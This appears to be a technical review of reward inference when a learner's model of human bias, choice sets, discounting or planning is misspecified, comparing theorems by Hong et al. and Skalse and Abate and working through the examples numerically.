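Chan and colleagues also tested learners that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness. In one test, the demonstrator planned a fixed number of steps ahead and the learner assumed a low discount factor. In another, the demonstrator had a low discount factor and the learner assumed it planned a fixed number of steps ahead. Both learners did significantly better than learners that assumed Boltzmann noise.

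The two kinds of short-sightedness lead to much the same choices at the fork. A person who plans only three steps ahead doesn't notice the far goal, so she goes near when θ is 1 or 4, as does someone who discounts at 0.5. If the far goal is worth 100, the three-step planner still goes near, but the discounter goes far at all three values of θ. A learner that assumes a discount of 0.5 and β = 1 therefore gives a low probability to the planner going near. When she does so and θ is 1, the learner gives 69 per cent to θ = 4 and 19 per cent to the true value. A learner that assumes a discount of 0.99 gives them 93 and 5 per cent. The lower discount makes the error smaller because it halves the value of the near goal, so the difference between a θ of 1 and a θ of 4 has less effect.

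This success covers two biases that both push people towards nearer rewards. Biases with less in common can produce similar behaviour for different reasons. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, and still finishes late after several long nights. Her mistake is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. A learner that attributed her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing through the night. A machine acting on that inference might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

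Chan and colleagues caution that an approximate model of a person's irrationality may be enough to outperform the Boltzmann assumption, but a learner needs a precise model to gain from that irrationality. A learner gains if its log loss is lower than it would be with a rational demonstrator it modelled correctly. At the fork, the loss with a rational demonstrator is no better than the prior's, so even a rough guess at the discount can improve on it. Where a rational person's choices reveal a good deal, a learner with a rough model could easily outperform the Boltzmann assumption and still do worse than it would with a rational demonstrator.

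### Options the person never considered

A learner can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping catches her eye. She never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts. If a robot assumes she saw both packets, it infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

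A learner can make the same error about the commuter. Suppose θ is again equally likely to be 8 or 12, but she doesn't know that the train exists, so she takes the bus whatever θ is. A learner that models her as having turned down the train lowers the probability of θ = 12 to 0.14, and its average log loss rises from 0.69 to 1.05.

If the person does something outside the learner's assumed set of options, the learner can detect the error and fall back on a safe action. Freedman and colleagues therefore study errors that can't be detected this way. They classify these errors by how the assumed set of options relates to the person's real set, and by whether the person had access to the best option in either set. In their experiments, a simulated person chose the best available route across a 20 × 20 grid containing lava, while the learner assumed Boltzmann noise. Regret is the true reward a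 robot lost by inferring from the wrong set of options instead of the right one.

| Class | Learner's assumed set | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Smaller than the real set | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Larger than the real set | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Overlaps the real set | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Larger than the real set | No | 0.23 |
| B3 | Overlaps the real set | No | 2.06 |

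The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors made no difference to what the robot did. The mean in B3 was high, at 2.06, because of a few very bad cases. The worst had a regret of 24.7, compared with 1.6 for the worst case in B2. With only 24 cases per class, B3's mean is uncertain, with a standard error of about 1.3, but the experiment shows that extreme failures can happen.

In those failures, the learner infers the opposite of the truth. Suppose a person dislikes lava and considers two routes of equal length, one crossing five lava squares and the other crossing nine. She takes the one with five. The learner leaves out the route with nine and assumes she turned down a route with two. Her route crosses the most lava in the learner's assumed set, so she appears to be seeking it out. If the learner starts with equal probabilities that she values a lava square at −1 or +1, and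 assumes β = 1, it assigns a 95 per cent probability to her liking lava.

Adding the missing route to the assumed set removes most of the error. If the learner's model includes all three routes, her avoiding the one with nine lava squares also counts as evidence, and the probability that she likes lava falls to 27 per cent. With only the two routes she actually considered, it would be 2 per cent. A larger assumed set prevents the worst case because it includes every option she really rejected. Unless she had only one option, the set therefore contains at least one that she liked less than her choice.

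Freedman and colleagues also prove that some of these errors cancel out on average. Their theorem requires that the person would make the same choice from either set, and that the learner is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the reverse. Swapping the sets then turns any loss into an equal gain, so the expected regret is zero. These requirements are demanding. If the person makes the same choice from either set whatever her reward, a learner that modeled her as never erring would draw the same conclusion whichever set it assumed. The theorem's gains and losses therefore arise only because the learner wrongly assumes Boltzmann noise in her choices. Real mistakes are also unlikely to be symmetrical, since a learner with a full map will more often assume people considered options they missed than overlook options they had.

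Freedman and colleagues advise erring towards assuming that the person had more options. This makes the reversal in B3 less likely, but a robot can also go wrong by assuming too many options. The peanut shopper's robot made this error, and so did the learner in the paper's one experiment with a realistic bias. In that experiment, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at a square called the goal, since people tend to hear "goal" as the place to finish. The one route that avoided lava altogether ended elsewhere, so she took a long route through lava. The learner assumed she had considered the lava-free route and rejected it, and the regret was 0.67, almost three times the average for B2. Freedman and colleagues also propose that a robot could ask the person which options she had considered, which would have caught this mistake.

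## How much reward error a given model error can cause

At the fork, a learner that assumed a discount of 0.7 did almost as well as one that assumed the true discount of 0.5. If small errors in a bias model always did so little harm, each improvement in the model would bring the learner closer to the true reward. But even a nearly correct model could be unsafe if some small errors do much more harm.

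Two groups have tried to answer this question with theorems. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) conclude in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that better models of people lead to better inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate (2023, 2024) conclude that a very mild error in the model can produce a very large error in the reward.

### A person built around the data

Hong and colleagues study a learner that picks the single θ under which the observed actions are most probable. They measure the error in its model of the person by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's true policy and the assumed one. This is the log of the ratio of the true probability to the assumed probability, averaged over the actions the person takes. If a commuter takes the train 88 per cent of the time and the model predicts 73 per cent, the divergence is 0.067. The divergence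 is zero for a perfect model and infinite if the commuter does something to which the model assigns zero probability. The reward error is the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one.

Hong and colleagues' negative theorem applies to continuous actions, such as steering. For any assumed model, recorded set of actions and limit on the divergence, however small, they construct a person who stays within that limit in every state. This person's true θ is still so far from the learner's estimate that the squared error exceeds half its largest possible value.

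Suppose a person behaves as the learner's model predicts, except that under one particular reward, θ*, she is more likely to choose exactly the recorded actions. These spikes in probability can be so narrow that they hardly affect the divergence between the model and her actual behavior. The learner's model omits the spikes, so the learner infers whichever θ best explains the actions without them. A learner whose model included them would infer θ*. Since θ* can be any reward, the two estimates can be far apart.

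In the paper's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ is roughly the number she likes best. Her θ is close to 0, but she is also drawn to a tiny interval around 1, which makes her a billion times more likely to pick numbers there than the model predicts. When she picks 1, the learner wrongly infers that θ is close to 1.

Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice, and the construction supports their view because the hypothetical person is defined to fit a recording that already exists. The spikes contain so little total probability that a new recording of the same person would almost certainly miss them, and with enough new data the learner would find her real θ.

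### When the error stays in proportion

Their positive theorem limits the average reward error:

E[ ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

Here θ̃ is the learner's estimate, and the average on the right is over the states the person visits under her true reward. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. It requires the log of each action's probability, plotted against θ, to bend downwards everywhere at least as sharply as the parabola −(c/2)θ². Each action then has one value of θ that explains it best, and other values explain it less well the further they are from that one.

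With unlimited data, a short argument gives the bound. At the true θ, the assumed model's average log-probability for the person's actions falls short of the true policy's by exactly the KL divergence. The learner's estimate fits at least as well as the true θ, and strong log-concavity makes the difference in fit at least c/2 times the squared distance between them. That difference cannot exceed the whole shortfall, so the squared distance is at most 2/c times the divergence. (The published proof takes a longer route and averages one term over the wrong policy, but the bound survives.)

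Hong and colleagues require both the person's policy and the learner's model to be log-concave. The short argument makes this assumption only about the learner's model. This is helpful because a designer can check that model, while nobody can check how a real person's behaviour would change if her reward were different.

The bound depends heavily on c. In the earlier example, a person chooses between an action with reward θ and one with reward zero. Suppose θ is 1 and her β is 2, but the learner assumes a β of 1. She takes the better action 88 per cent of the time, while the learner's model predicts 73 per cent at the true θ, so the divergence is 0.067. The learner infers that θ is 2, which is a squared error of 1. If the possible values of θ run from 0 to 2, c is 0.105 and the bound is 1.28, close to the actual error. If they run from 0 to 10, c drops to 0.000045 because she rarely errs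 when θ is large. The bound then rises to about 3,000, although the squared error cannot exceed 100.

Log-concavity can also fail altogether. Hong and colleagues expect it to hold when a person who abandons an action as a reward rises never returns to it as the reward rises further. They give a counterexample on a 3 × 3 grid, where moving up from the centre is best if θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between, so seeing someone move up is evidence for both ranges.

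### Numbers in the corollaries

For particular biases, Hong and colleagues also limit the divergence itself. If the person discounts at γ* and the learner assumes γ̃, the average divergence is at most

2 × |A| × R_max × |γ̃ − γ*| / [ (1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*) ]

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest size a reward can have. With four actions, a maximum reward of 1 and discounts of 0.99 and 0.9, this is 720.

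With rewards between −1 and 1 and an assumed discount of 0.99, the values of two actions can differ by at most 200, so the divergence cannot exceed about 201 whatever the person does. A limit of 720 therefore guarantees nothing new. For the limit to be 0.1, two discounts near 0.99 would have to agree to within about a millionth.

The corollary for mistaken beliefs about the environment is similar, but it replaces the difference between discounts with Δ, the largest total difference in next-state probabilities after any action, and the denominator with (1 − γ)². If the person believes that a probability of 0.80 is 0.79, and the other figures stay the same, then Δ is 0.02 and the limit is 1,600.

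These figures come from a loose proof that adds up the worst possible effect at every future step, so the real divergence may be tiny. The corollaries show that the divergence shrinks to zero as the mistaken discount or belief approaches the true one, but they don't guarantee a usefully small divergence for errors of realistic size.

### Gridworlds, a lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues tested the effect of ordinary-sized errors by simulating demonstrators in three 8 × 4 gridworlds with a goal worth θ, a nearer waypoint worth 1, and lava that trapped the demonstrator. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in a direction she hadn't chosen. The true θ was 3, and the learner considered 64 values between 1 and 4. Some demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping and headed for the goal too readily, while others discounted future rewards too steeply and settled for the waypoint.

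In all three grids, the reward error was small when the divergence was small, and it grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased. The same mistake about slipping caused a larger reward error in one grid than in the others, but it also produced a larger divergence there. The divergence therefore predicted the reward error better than the size of the mistaken belief did.

The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown θ was the pad's horizontal position. One set of simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the craft sideways, and another had not finished learning to fly.

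Ten people played a version of the game with simpler controls, and Hong and colleagues trained one policy to imitate their pooled flights. The players generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. The learner first used a near-optimal model of the pilot, then mixed in more and more of the imitated human policy. As the human share rose, both the divergence and the reward error fell.

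This is encouraging, but the test is easy because mixing in more of the true policy is bound to reduce the divergence, and the last model in the series is the true policy itself. Real progress in modelling people would be less direct. For example, psychologists might correct the account of how pilots misjudge gravity but still leave out their slow reactions. In every experiment, the learner also knew everything about the reward except one number. The plots agree with the theorem's prediction, but they don't directly test whether the policies were log-concave.

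### Which errors a model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask for a stronger guarantee. They assume the learner has unlimited data, and so knows the person's policy exactly. The learner returns some reward that would produce that policy under its bias model. The model is robust to a particular kind of error if, whatever the true reward is, every reward the learner could return is close enough to it. They also require that the returned rewards would be close enough if the model were correct, and that the model can explain every policy the person might follow.

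In the 2023 paper, two rewards are "close enough" if they have the same optimal policies or, under a stricter definition, if they rank all policies in the same order.

A model that assumes perfect optimality is not robust to any error in either sense. The Boltzmann model recovers the right optimal policies from anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often, even if their errors don't follow the Boltzmann formula. Many systematic biases violate this condition because they make an inferior action the most common one. If the learner must recover the whole ranking, the only error the Boltzmann model tolerates is a wrong β.

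Neither model is robust to even a small error in the discount or the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate cautioned that this result requires the rankings to match exactly, and supposed that a nearly correct discount would still give a similar ranking. To test that, they needed a way to measure how similar two rankings are.

### Measuring distance by how policies rank

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how much two rewards differ using the STARC distance. Two kinds of change to a reward don't affect how policies rank: potential shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. For each reward, the calculation considers all the versions these changes can produce and keeps the one whose numbers have the smallest sum of squares. It then rescales that version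 to length 1, so that scale doesn't count either. The STARC distance is half the Euclidean distance between the two rescaled rewards.

In a problem with one state, the first part of the calculation amounts to subtracting the average reward. Suppose there are three actions, with true rewards of 10, 7 and 4.

| Inferred rewards | Euclidean distance from the truth | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 14, 8 | 12.8 | 0 |
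| 10, 4, 7 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| 4, 7, 10 | 8.5 | 1 |

Doubling every reward produces the largest Euclidean distance but does no harm, while completely reversing the reward produces the largest possible STARC distance. For a given environment and discount, a small STARC distance guarantees that a machine optimising the inferred reward will lose only a small share of the difference between the best and worst policies. If the distance is large, relying on the inferred reward could lead the machine to choose the much worse of some pair of policies.

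The second row has a distance of 0.5 because it swaps the two inferior actions, but the machine might never have to choose between them. If it can always take the first action, it loses nothing. By Skalse and Abate's formula, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between rewards, and perpendicular rewards are 0.71 apart. They nevertheless call 0.5 very large and say it corresponds to nearly perpendicular rewards. It is still a serious error by this measure, since it is also the distance between any reward that distinguishes between policies and one that values them all equally.

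### A discount that is wrong by 0.01

Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount differs at all from the person's, nothing can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5, so a nearly correct discount does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking. This holds for the optimal and Boltzmann models, and for any other model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged. The environment only needs to have at least one state where actions affect what happens next.

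An example in the paper's appendix shows why. A person can go straight to her destination or stop on the way. Suppose the direct route is worth 5, and the route with a stop gives a reward of 0 for the first leg and 6 for the second. She discounts at 0.91, so stopping is worth 5.46 to her, and with Boltzmann noise and a β of 1 she stops 61 per cent of the time. The learner wrongly assumes a discount of 0.90. If it keeps the direct route at 5, it can explain her behaviour with any pair of rewards for the two legs that makes stopping worth 5.46 at a discount of 0.90.

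| First leg | Second leg | Value of stopping at 0.90 | Value of stopping at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.07 | 5.46 | 5.52 |
| 90 | −93.93 | 5.46 | 4.52 |

Both rows fit her choices perfectly, and the first is almost right. The second is a shaped version of the first, with 90 added to the first leg and 100 subtracted from the second leg. These changes cancel only at a discount of 0.90, so if the learner returns the second row, a machine that plans with her real discount of 0.91 will take the direct route, which she likes less. Many pairs of rewards would also fit if the learner used the right discount, but all of them would make stopping worth 5.46 at 0.91.

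A smaller error in the discount can still cause the same reversal, but the misleading reward has to be more extreme. For example, if the person discounted at 0.901, rewards of 900 and about −994 would cause it.

Wrong transition probabilities cause a similar failure. Suppose a grid is slippery, so that someone who moves right lands directly right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each of these outcomes. Another gives −1 for landing directly right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both rewards give the opposite values for the corresponding outcomes to the left, a person on the slippery grid behaves identically under the two. On a grid without slipping, the person would go right under the first reward and left under the second.

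Skalse and Abate's third negative result concerns small errors in the policy itself, which also arise when a learner estimates the policy from a limited sample. They prove that no continuous model can guarantee a STARC distance below 1 after such an error, however small it is. A model is continuous if a slight change in the reward changes the policy only slightly, as in the Boltzmann model. In that model, a person with a β of 1 who has two options takes the first 50.25 per cent of the time if its reward is 0.01 higher than the second's and 49.75 per cent of the time if it is 0.01 lower, so an error of half a percentage point in the policy can reverse the inferred ranking.

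In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this proof shows a problem only for rewards very close to zero, and that such rewards may be unlikely. A person who is almost indifferent also has little to lose from the reversal. The result about discounts is more worrying because it doesn't depend on near-indifference.

### One example, two verdicts

The two groups would assess even the example of the person with the misjudged β differently. The learner inferred that θ was 2 instead of 1. This is an error by Hong and colleagues' measure, but the STARC distance between the two rewards is zero because the same action is better either way. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01, by contrast, are very close as parameters but have the largest possible STARC distance.

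Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring reward error by the squared distance between parameters. The criticism is fair when the parameters are a long list of rewards. It has less force when the parameter is, for example, the position of a landing pad, because a small error in the position leads to a small error in what the machine will do. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that squared distance may suit some rewards badly. They chose not to measure performance in a new environment because an unfavourable environment can magnify any disagreement between two rewards. The STARC distance also has this difficulty, since it applies to one environment and one discount at a time.

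A second criticism is that Hong and colleagues assume exactly one reward fits the data best, which is seldom true. This assumption explains most of the disagreement. Suppose the learner in the route example already knows the rewards for the direct route and the first leg. With the wrong discount, it infers a reward of 6.07 for the second leg instead of 6, an error of about 1 per cent. The reversal is possible only when the learner must infer the rewards for both legs.

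The constant c reflects the same difference. If the learner can shape the reward without changing its predictions, the log-probability of every action is flat in that direction, so c is zero and Hong and colleagues' bound is infinite. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses this kind of curvature to measure how much a learner can infer about a reward from each environment, and finds that no amount of data helps in a flat direction. Skalse and Abate's examples about discounts and dynamics lie in flat directions, so they don't contradict the bound.

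Skalse and Abate also object that strong log-concavity is opaque and that Hong and colleagues never establish whether it usually holds. Hong and colleagues do offer an intuition and a counterexample, but they agree that the condition is a limitation and hope to find a weaker one. They warn that someone who relied on the bound when its conditions failed could unknowingly get a catastrophically bad reward.

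The two groups also differ in what they count as failure. Hong and colleagues average over datasets and over the states that one person visits under her true reward. Under Skalse and Abate's definition, a single bad pair of rewards makes a model fail, even if the model works for nearly every reward a person might have. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) helps connect the two views by proving that, for any reward that fits the true problem, some reward that fits the learner's estimate of the problem lies nearby, at a distance that depends on the errors in the estimate. In the route example, the reward with legs of 0 and 6.07 is one such nearby reward, but the theorem doesn't ensure that the learner will choose it over the one with legs of 90 and −93.93.

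### Ruling out strange rewards

A learner could avoid the bad choice by ruling out extreme rewards. In the route example, if all rewards must lie between −10 and 10, every pair that fits her behaviour makes stopping worth at least 5.41 at a discount of 0.91. The machine would then stop, as she prefers.

Limiting the size of the rewards is not enough to overturn the theorem. If we divide all the true rewards by ten, the direct route is worth 0.5 and stopping is worth 0.546. Legs of 9 and −9.39 then fit her behaviour and stay within the limit, but they make stopping worth only 0.452 at 0.91. The ranking reverses again, although the mistake loses her just 0.046. The STARC distance is no smaller than for the original reversal, because it ignores the scale of the rewards.

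Adding a lower limit on how much the person's choices matter to her would remove these cases too. With both limits, the guarantee that Skalse and Abate found missing holds for a Boltzmann learner, so a small enough error in the discount leads to only a small STARC distance. This follows from their result that a Boltzmann policy determines the reward up to changes that don't affect the ranking. The argument doesn't establish how small the error must be, and in a long task it could have to be impractically small.

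In a more drastic example from Skalse and Abate, the reward can be non-zero for only one transition between states, so a wrong discount no longer affects which policies are optimal. They also point out that a guarantee need not cover every possible reward. If a learner always returns a reward from a restricted set that contains the true reward with 95 per cent probability, and its model is robust within that set, the returned reward will be accurate at least 95 per cent of the time.

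More recent results also depend on restrictions. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives a small example without restrictions in which the demonstrator is optimal, yet every policy the machine could choose in a new environment is arbitrarily bad under some reward that fits the demonstrations. The machine therefore can't use worst-case performance to choose between policies unless it limits the size of the rewards.

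*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bounds the error in a recovered reward by the errors in the estimated Q-values and in the estimated log of the person's policy. The policy error is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.99, and by factors that grow when the data cover the states poorly. This bound limits the harm from estimating a policy imprecisely. An unrecognised bias is a different problem, because the learner can know the person's policy perfectly and still misinterpret it.

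The bound in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers a demonstrator who departs from the learner's model, if the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the learner can observe her under several known sets of dynamics. The error that more demonstrations cannot remove is proportional to how much value she loses by the model's standard. This is closer to what a designer needs, because a bias that seldom loses her much value adds little error to the inferred reward. But the bound measures her loss against a model with the right dynamics and planning horizon, so someone still has to know how the task works and how far ahead to count its rewards.

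All of these guarantees require the true reward to be among those that the learner considers. Skalse and Abate note that this is hard to ensure. Some travellers love setting out and dread arriving, so a rule that excludes the reward with legs of 90 and −93.93 can exclude the true reward, even though the rule seems sensible. The learner will then explain these travellers' journeys with a different reward, which may fit them perfectly.

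## Where an accurate bias model could come from

In the examples where a bias helped, the learner was told what the bias was. Outside a simulation, the learner has to find out. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it cannot do so from behaviour alone.

Their learner knows the person's policy perfectly and has to split it into a planner and a reward. A pair fits if the planner, given that reward, returns the observed policy. For any reward, some planner fits, because a planner can ignore the reward and return the observed policy.

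Suppose the commuter takes the train every evening. The table lists four pairs that fit this behavior and what a machine would do for her if it accepted each one.

| Planner | Reward | Machine's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the option with the highest value | Train worth 7.56, bus worth 7 | Train |
| Picks the option with the lowest value | Train worth −7.56, bus worth −7 | Bus |
| Takes the train whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Either |
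| Picks whatever pays most immediately | 1 for doing what she does, 0 for anything else | Train |

Watching her in other circumstances doesn't help. If the connection began to fail half the time, the train would be worth 5.4 to the first planner, which would switch to the bus. The second planner would compare −5.4 for the train with −7 for the bus and also switch. The last two pairs can reproduce any policy, including one that switches. Potential shaping is a milder problem, because a learner can sometimes resolve it by observing people who discount the future differently or live in different surroundings.

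The machine has no safe choice either, because whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann get this bound by applying a theorem by Everitt and others. For example, if each of two options has a reward between −1 and 1, the worst possible loss is 2, and a machine that chooses by tossing a coin can still lose 1 on average.

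### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Preferring the simplest pair does not reliably pick out the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A program that produces a planner and a reward needs only one more short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to produce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The third and fourth pairs in the table take only a few instructions to build from the policy, so they are among the simplest. The second pair is the first with two minus signs added, so those two are almost equally simple.

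This argument assumes a programming language that can express these operations briefly. Someone could design a language in which the true pair had the shortest description, but they would need to know the true pair first. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered measures that count a program's running time and found that these don't solve the problem.

They also argue that the pair a sensible observer would choose is more complex than the strange ones. For example, to describe anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, a planner has to include how strong the effect is and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so choosing a sensible pair requires information that isn't in the policy. This part of the argument is a conjecture. Even without it, the minus signs leave a learner that relies on simplicity unable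 to tell a reward from its opposite.

Two opposite rewards can both be plausible explanations of the same behaviour, unlike the reward of a commuter who tries to get the worst journey. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player holds a full house that only one unlikely hand can beat. Her opponent has been betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and think, based on the odds, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think his confidence means he has the unlikely hand. Seeing her play when she knew his cards would help an observer tell which, but only if the observer assumed that she wanted the same thing both times.

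### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing premises normative assumptions. These assumptions concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation cannot supply them. People often agree about what others want and what mistakes others make, so they must share some of these assumptions.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* uses three assumptions. One is that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. It must be combined with one of the other two, because someone who seeks the lowest value could do so in every task.

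The second assumption is that the person is close to optimal. This rules out the planner that seeks the lowest value and the one that ignores rewards, but it doesn't rule out a reward of 1 for each action the person takes. Her behaviour is perfectly optimal for that reward, so a learner that allowed it could interpret every bias as a preference. Shah and colleagues excluded this reward by letting rewards depend on the demonstrator's position but not on her actions.

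The third is that the learner knows the person's reward in some tasks. If the commuter has been promised money for getting home early and takes the faster route, she isn't trying to get the lowest reward. The learner can then apply what it has learned about her planning to tasks where it doesn't know the reward.

### Training a network to plan like the demonstrator

Shah and colleagues built a learner around a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers approximate repeated Bellman updates. The network takes a map and a reward, performs ten of these updates and returns a probability for each action in each square. Training can change the updates themselves, so the network can learn to plan as a biased person would. The learner can also infer a reward by holding the network fixed and gradually adjusting the reward until the network's policy matches the demonstrator's.

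Their first method trained the network to reproduce 7,000 policies given the rewards behind them. It then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000 policies from the same kind of demonstrator.

The second method received 8,000 policies and no rewards. It first trained the network on 7,000 simulated optimal demonstrators and used the result to make an initial estimate of the rewards. It then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the biased policies. Without the initial training on optimal demonstrators, acting on the inferred rewards earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum, which shows that the ambiguity is a problem in practice as well as in theory.

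Both methods were tested on the demonstrators described earlier, six without Boltzmann noise and six with it. The table gives the percentage of the maximum reward that a machine earned, on average, by planning with the inferred reward.

| Learner | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network trained on Boltzmann choices | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
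| First method (some rewards known) | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Second method (near-optimality assumed) | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact rational planner | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Both methods did better on average than either fixed assumption, but much of the advantage came from handling noise. A learner that was told only whether the demonstrator was noisy, and chose between the two fixed assumptions accordingly, would have averaged 85.7. The first method scored 3.8 points higher than that and the second 0.7 points higher. Nearly all of the first method's 3.8-point advantage came from the two noisy hyperbolic discounters.

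### Was the approximate planner at fault?

Chan and colleagues note that Shah and colleagues attributed the small benefit to the network being more brittle than exact planning. The results for the optimal demonstrator, who has no bias to learn, support this: the first method scored 86.9 per cent with her, and the exact planner scored 98.1. The exact planner also did better than both methods with every noiseless demonstrator, although its model of five of the six was wrong. The network's use of only ten updates may have contributed. If each update carries information one square further, the network cannot take account of a reward more than about ten squares away, and the grids were 14 squares wide.

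Another reason may be that there was little to gain. With noiseless demonstrators on these grids, an exact planner with the wrong bias already earns 95.8 per cent, so even a flawless bias model could add at most 4.2 points. The network's errors still explain why the learned planners fell behind.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare three learners on the same noisy demonstrators. The first would have an exact planner with the right bias and noise, the second an exact planner with the right noise but no bias, and the third a trained network. The gap between the first and second would show how much knowing the bias helps, and the gap between the first and third would show how much performance is lost by approximating and learning the planner. Some grids should have a best plan that trades several rewards against each other. Chan and colleagues compared learners like the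 first two in their random MDPs, where knowing the bias helped a great deal, but they didn't train a network there.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) infers rewards without a planner. It uses tasks with known rewards to train one network to summarise a person's behaviour in a task and another to predict the reward of any given state from that summary. It reports near-ceiling performance on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. This is indirect evidence that the demonstrations contained enough information to infer good rewards, and that the earlier learner's network failed to extract it.

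The fork shows why this can work. Suppose the training data come from people who discount at 0.5, with θ equally often 0, 1 and 4. They go near when θ is 1 or 4, so a network trained to minimise squared error will learn to predict 2.5 after a near choice and 0 after a far one. Bayes' rule would give the same averages with the correct planner, even though nobody specified the discount for the network. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best possible inference as the data grow, provided people behave the same way in training and in use. For someone who discounts at 0.99, the network would still predict 0 after every far choice, but the correct average is 1.67. The network has no explicit discount setting, so nobody could correct this error by changing one.

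### Measuring a bias where the reward is known

Researchers who want an explicit bias model can estimate it from tasks with known rewards. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β this way. Schwarzer and colleagues mention others who inferred people's beliefs about how a task works, and one group that estimated drivers' skill knowing only that drivers want to avoid obstacles. The driving study is encouraging because it needed little knowledge of the reward.

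An experimenter can measure a person's discount at the fork by setting θ to known values. If a person who makes no random errors goes near when θ is 1 and far when it is 0.5, her discount lies between 0.47 and 0.56. The learner can then use that range in a task where her reward is unknown.

An experimenter who is wrong about the reward will also be wrong about the bias, which Chan and colleagues give as a reason for using simulations. Suppose a participant has a discount factor of 0.99 but finds walking tiresome, so that each step is as bad for her as losing 2.3 points. She will go far when θ is 0 and near when it is 1 or 4, exactly like someone who has a discount factor of 0.5 and doesn't mind walking. An experimenter who thinks she cares only about points will conclude that she is short-sighted.

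Assigned rewards may also fail to trigger the bias. A person who gives in to donuts on her way to the cafe might walk past a square labelled "donut store, 10 points", because points she can spend only after the experiment don't tempt her. Noise from awkward controls is probably similar whether the goal is assigned or personal, so β seems easier than hyperbolic discounting to measure with assigned rewards.

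An estimate of a person's biases also has to hold in a new task. Shah and colleagues assume that people plan consistently across tasks, but call this a strong assumption because people probably have different biases and rules of thumb in different kinds of task. Wiegand found that a person's discounting also varies over time, so an estimate could become outdated. It would be safest to measure the biases shortly before the learner uses the estimate, in a similar task, but the person's reward may be just as hard to know in that task.

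### Models trained on human choices

Large collections of human decisions could show which biases are common and how strong they usually are. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) describes a language model trained on realistic calculations of expected value. Its internal representations predicted people's choices between gambles, and between earlier and later payments, better than many existing behavioural models. Representations from LLaMA-1-65B, a language model with much more general training, predicted risky choices poorly without further training on human decisions.

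A model of this kind can act as a planner because researchers state the amounts, probabilities and delays in the experiments and assume that participants want the money. Most records of everyday behaviour contain no such information. A system trained on millions of journeys might predict perfectly that the commuter will take the bus without being able to determine whether she dislikes the train or underestimates her chance of catching the connection. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner could predict everything its subject would do but couldn't infer her reward.

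Data from many people also describe the population better than any one person in it. If half of people discount at 0.5 and half at 0.99, then half take the near option at the fork when θ is 1. A model that treats them as one typical person will treat the consistent difference between them as noise. It would be better to use the data as a prior over discounts, which the learner could narrow for each person with a few choices at known stakes.

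### What language models expect of people

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about human error, so a reward learner might use one to predict how a person with a given reward would behave. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, compared the outputs of models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 with a large dataset of human decisions. The models' simulations and predictions of people's choices both fit expected value theory, in which a person always takes the option with the highest average payoff, more closely than people's actual choices did.

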